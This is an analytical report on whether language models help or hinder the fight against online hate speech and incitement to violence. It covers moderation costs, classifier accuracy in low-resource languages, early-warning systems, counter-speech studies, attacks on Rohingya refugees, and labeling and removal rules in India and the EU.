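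In a simulation with the number of moderators that Twitter reported, working down such a list prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still on Twitter, and violent ones were no more likely than others to be gone. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to be gone. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of a technical limit. This is convincing for English and German but less convincing for the languages of Ethiopia and Myanmar, because the study included only languages for which researchers had already built hate speech datasets.

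Moderation can become expensive even in a small market. *NaijaHate* (2024) estimated that moderators could find 60% of the hate speech on Nigerian Twitter by reviewing about 9,200 tweets a day. To find 76%, they would have to review a tenth of all posts, or about 92,000 a day.

### Accuracy in low-resource languages

Researchers often report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught. A perfect model scores 100.

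*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short sentences that native speakers had checked, written in Southeast Asian languages. The table gives the F1 scores of four of the models.

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89 | 83 | 80 | 86 |
| Gemma | 80 | 77 | 77 | 78 |
| DeepSeek | 74 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Pangea | 68 | 54 | 57 | 57 |

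The models recognized open threats and slurs fairly well. They did worst on sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it, so a platform that relied on them might delete replies from people trying to calm a conflict. Extra training on local examples helped many of the smaller models but made some worse in some languages.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would work on a real platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test in which models averaged 87.2% on this kind of prepared sentence and 9.4% on a representative sample of tweets. The test used average precision, which falls sharply when hateful posts are rare.

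*A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had an F1 score of 71 at detecting abuse in Tigrinya comments, about 15 points below a much smaller model trained for the task. A small version of Llama labeled 96.9% of the comments abusive, which makes it useless as a filter. The leading models improved when they also received the title and a description of the video.

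*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrail models, which screen the requests that people send to chatbots, in ten African languages, including Amharic, Oromo and Hausa. Nearly half of these models scored 53.1 or less at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The test had about equal numbers of each, so random guessing would score about 50. Small models that the researchers trained on their own data performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A short request to a chatbot differs from a public post, but the result suggests that good local data can matter more than a bigger model.

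None of these tests covers Burmese. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than most of those tested and probably do better, but better performance does not solve the problem of rare events.

### What early-warning systems take in

Early-warning systems are meant to identify places at risk before violence starts. The UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, published in 2014, is a checklist for analysts. D'Alessandra and Gildea explain in *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* that it has 14 risk factors. Eight of them, including the perpetrators' motives, capacity to act and preparations, apply to all atrocity crimes. Each of the other six is specific to genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

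Each factor has more specific indicators. Those for preparations include propaganda, inflammatory language, arms purchases and attacks on people's rights. The framework has no formula for combining the indicators, so much depends on the analyst's judgment. UN investigators used the framework for Burundi and Myanmar.

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project uses a statistical model instead. According to Augusta Free Press' *Holocaust Memorial Museum unveils genocide prevention tool*, the project highlights countries where the risk is greatest, has persisted or has changed significantly. For each of more than 160 countries, the model uses about 30 public measures, such as population, infant mortality, political freedoms, armed conflict and past mass killings. It uses earlier cases to estimate each country's chance of a new mass killing within about two years. The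 project defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups kill at least 1,000 civilians within a year for belonging to a particular group.

The museum reports that about two thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were already in the model's top 30. This is a useful record, but only one or two countries a year have a new mass killing, so most of the 30 will not have one in the next two years. The threshold for a mass killing also excludes most communal riots, including those in Muzaffarnagar, which killed more than 60 people.

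Monitoring speech could help predict when and where violence will happen, since annual national figures cannot show which district will be dangerous next week. There is some evidence that text helps with timing. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh found that changes in the topics of newspaper articles about a country helped predict when armed conflict would break out, even in countries that had been peaceful. But they used professional news reports to predict armed conflict, so the result may not apply to predicting riots from social media posts.

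Hateful posts are a noisy signal of coming violence because they are also common in places that remain peaceful. Language models could make the signal less reliable still, by letting a few people make a quiet town look close to a riot. Repeated false alarms might lead officials to ignore the warnings, and D'Alessandra and Gildea warn that a false alarm could also worsen tensions between communities. They recommend tracking dehumanizing speech and incitement by officials and armed groups, which seems more promising than counting all hateful posts because it takes account of who is speaking.

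Much of the writing on AI and early warning consists of proposals. *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025), the background paper for the museum's Sudikoff seminar, suggests using models for early warning, public education and counter-messaging, and sets out a research agenda. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* proposes using models to search social media, news and satellite images, particularly for regions that few analysts watch. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026) calls on policymakers to consider the risk of atrocities when they write rules for technology. These ideas are reasonable but are not evidence that models have predicted or prevented violence.

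Better warnings also achieve little if nobody acts on them. Facebook's staff rated Ethiopia at "dire" risk in 2021, the year Meareg was killed.

### Counter-speech and conversations that correct false beliefs

Counter-speech means replying to a hateful post instead of removing it. In *Empathy-Based Counterspeech Can Reduce Racist Hate Speech* (2021), Dominik Hangartner and colleagues tested counter-speech on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy led users to delete slightly more of their hateful posts and write slightly fewer new ones over the next four weeks. Replies that used humor or warned of consequences had no consistent effect.

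A model can write such replies almost for free, but they may not work as well. *Generative AI May Backfire for Counterspeech* (2024), by Dominik Bär and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content. Replies a language model wrote for each post did not reduce hate speech and may have increased it. A standard warning about consequences did reduce it. The two experiments had different results for warnings, so neither establishes a dependable method, but they do suggest that writing replies was never the main difficulty.

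Longer conversations have produced better results. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2025 study with the Anti-Defamation League, more than 1,200 people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory talked to a similar chatbot. Their belief fell by about 16%, and participants who had disliked Jews became more favorable toward them.

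Such conversations would be hard to use against a fast-spreading rumor. The participants had agreed to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot, but someone who has just heard that a neighbor's child is missing is unlikely to start such a conversation. The chatbot also needs reliable facts, and in the first hours after a killing it may have none. These conversations could be more useful in the months between crises, against old myths about another community.

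### The retreat from moderation and the Rohingya refugees

Platforms have cut back on moderation while these tools have improved. TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in October 2024 as it shifted toward AI moderation. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful conduct, and limit automatic searches to serious violations such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For lesser violations, it would wait for users to report them. Meta said that its systems had been removing too many legitimate posts, which is plausible because even a low error rate produces many false alarms when most posts are legitimate. But relying on reports means that someone has to see a post before anyone reviews it.

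In 2026 hatred of Rohingya refugees increased in several countries. In June, Morden's *What's behind the latest hate campaign against Rohingyas?* (2026) reported that checks by Malaysiakini suggested a disinformation campaign had triggered the increase in Malaysia. By October, Frontier Myanmar's *Monitoring online harassment of Rohingya* (2026) had discussed the rise in hate speech there and Meta's role in moderating it.

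That month, attackers threw Molotov cocktails at a Rohingya settlement in the Malaysian state of Johor. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) describes a campaign in which bots and fake accounts had been spreading AI-generated videos for months. Just before the attack, two clips on Facebook appeared to show young Rohingya calling Malays cowards and challenging them to a fight. A Rohingya man who appears in the clips says someone misused his photograph to make them. The police believe the clips triggered the attack.

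If the police are right, Johor is a stronger case than the clashes in Ujjain, because the attackers targeted a minority and the clips presented a grievance they could act on. But the police view is not proof, months of other hostile material had come before, and it is unclear whether the clips were fully AI-generated.

The cuts to moderation cannot explain all of this. In December 2023, more than a year before Meta's announcement, hundreds of young people in Banda Aceh, Indonesia, stormed a shelter and forced 137 Rohingya onto trucks. The UN refugee agency blamed a coordinated online campaign, which according to New Mandala included AI-generated images. Moderation was already weak then. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. The cuts have probably made moderation somewhat worse, though no study has measured their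 effect on violence against refugees.

New Mandala reports that Malaysia's communications regulator acted quickly against other viral falsehoods but took no comparable action against this campaign. In late October, Kelley Currie, the UN special rapporteur on Myanmar, warned that online hate groups might be creating the conditions for violence after the International Court of Justice's ruling.

### Labeling and removal rules in India and the EU

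India's amended Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Realistic synthetic images, audio and video must now carry a clear label and, where technically feasible, embedded data about their origin. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. When a court or an authorized official orders a platform to remove unlawful material, the platform must comply within three hours, down from 36. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post.

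Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply generative models to mark the output, including text, so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. A May 2026 agreement gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Organizations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to machine-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

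The EU's Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, governs the removal of synthetic media. It requires platforms to deal promptly with reports of illegal content, explain their decisions and let users appeal, but sets no general deadline in hours. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce wider risks, and can face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency rules. Tonneau and colleagues note that a separate inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open.

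Both systems would miss much of the material behind past violence. India's labeling rule does not cover text, so a machine-written rumor needs no label. The EU's disclosure duty does not apply to people who post for purely personal reasons, and a user of an open-weight model may be able to remove or avoid the marks. Labels also do little to deter people who share a video because they agree with it, and may make unlabeled fakes more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), where warnings on some false headlines led readers to trust others that had none.

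The Indian rules are easier to use against critics. Officials can order a removal without going to court, and the three-hour deadline leaves platforms little time to check whether a video is incitement or satire. The BJP leads the government, and its own state branches have published hateful AI-generated posts. In September 2025, before the amendment, the Patna High Court ordered the removal of an AI-generated video in which the opposition Congress party mocked Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A police force could also demand the removal of real footage of its own violence by calling it fake. Just Security uses the term "liar's dividend" for dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake.

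The right to appeal makes such abuse harder in the EU, although the threat of fines could still lead platforms to delete lawful posts. So far there is more evidence of weak enforcement than of excessive deletion. A strict removal law covered German tweets in 2022, yet Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful ones were no more likely to disappear than hateful tweets in other languages. The earlier study linking the same law to fewer attacks on refugees looked at areas with many far-right Facebook users, so the law may have affected Facebook more than Twitter.

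### Which side gains at each step

Language models speed up writing, which helps inciters more than fact-checkers. A model can produce an accusation in seconds, but a fact-checker who uses the same model still has to find out what happened.

Language models benefit inciters and moderators more equally when it comes to tailoring messages to an audience. Translation helps outsiders write for a community they do not know, but it also lets a platform's staff read complaints in languages none of them speak. In Tigrinya or Burmese, inciters probably keep an advantage, because local inciters need no model and moderators depend on tools that make many mistakes.

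Defenders could gain most by limiting who sees a message, since platforms control their ranking systems and can close accounts. Platforms currently leave much of this advantage unused. Some of the most useful measures do not require a model to understand the language. WhatsApp, which cannot read its users' encrypted messages, said a 2020 limit on forwarding reduced the spread of highly forwarded messages by 70%.

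Language models change little for organizers trying to gather a crowd or for the police. Software can easily find a public call that gives a time and place, so such a call may help the police more than the organizers if the police want to stop the attack. Organizers who recruit in person or in private groups leave much less to find.

Open-weight models have made it somewhat easier for careful inciters to avoid punishment. Inciters who use a commercial chatbot may leave a record that the company can give to investigators. Governments may be the clearest beneficiaries, because they can use their new powers to remove content posted by inciters or by the journalists who report on them.
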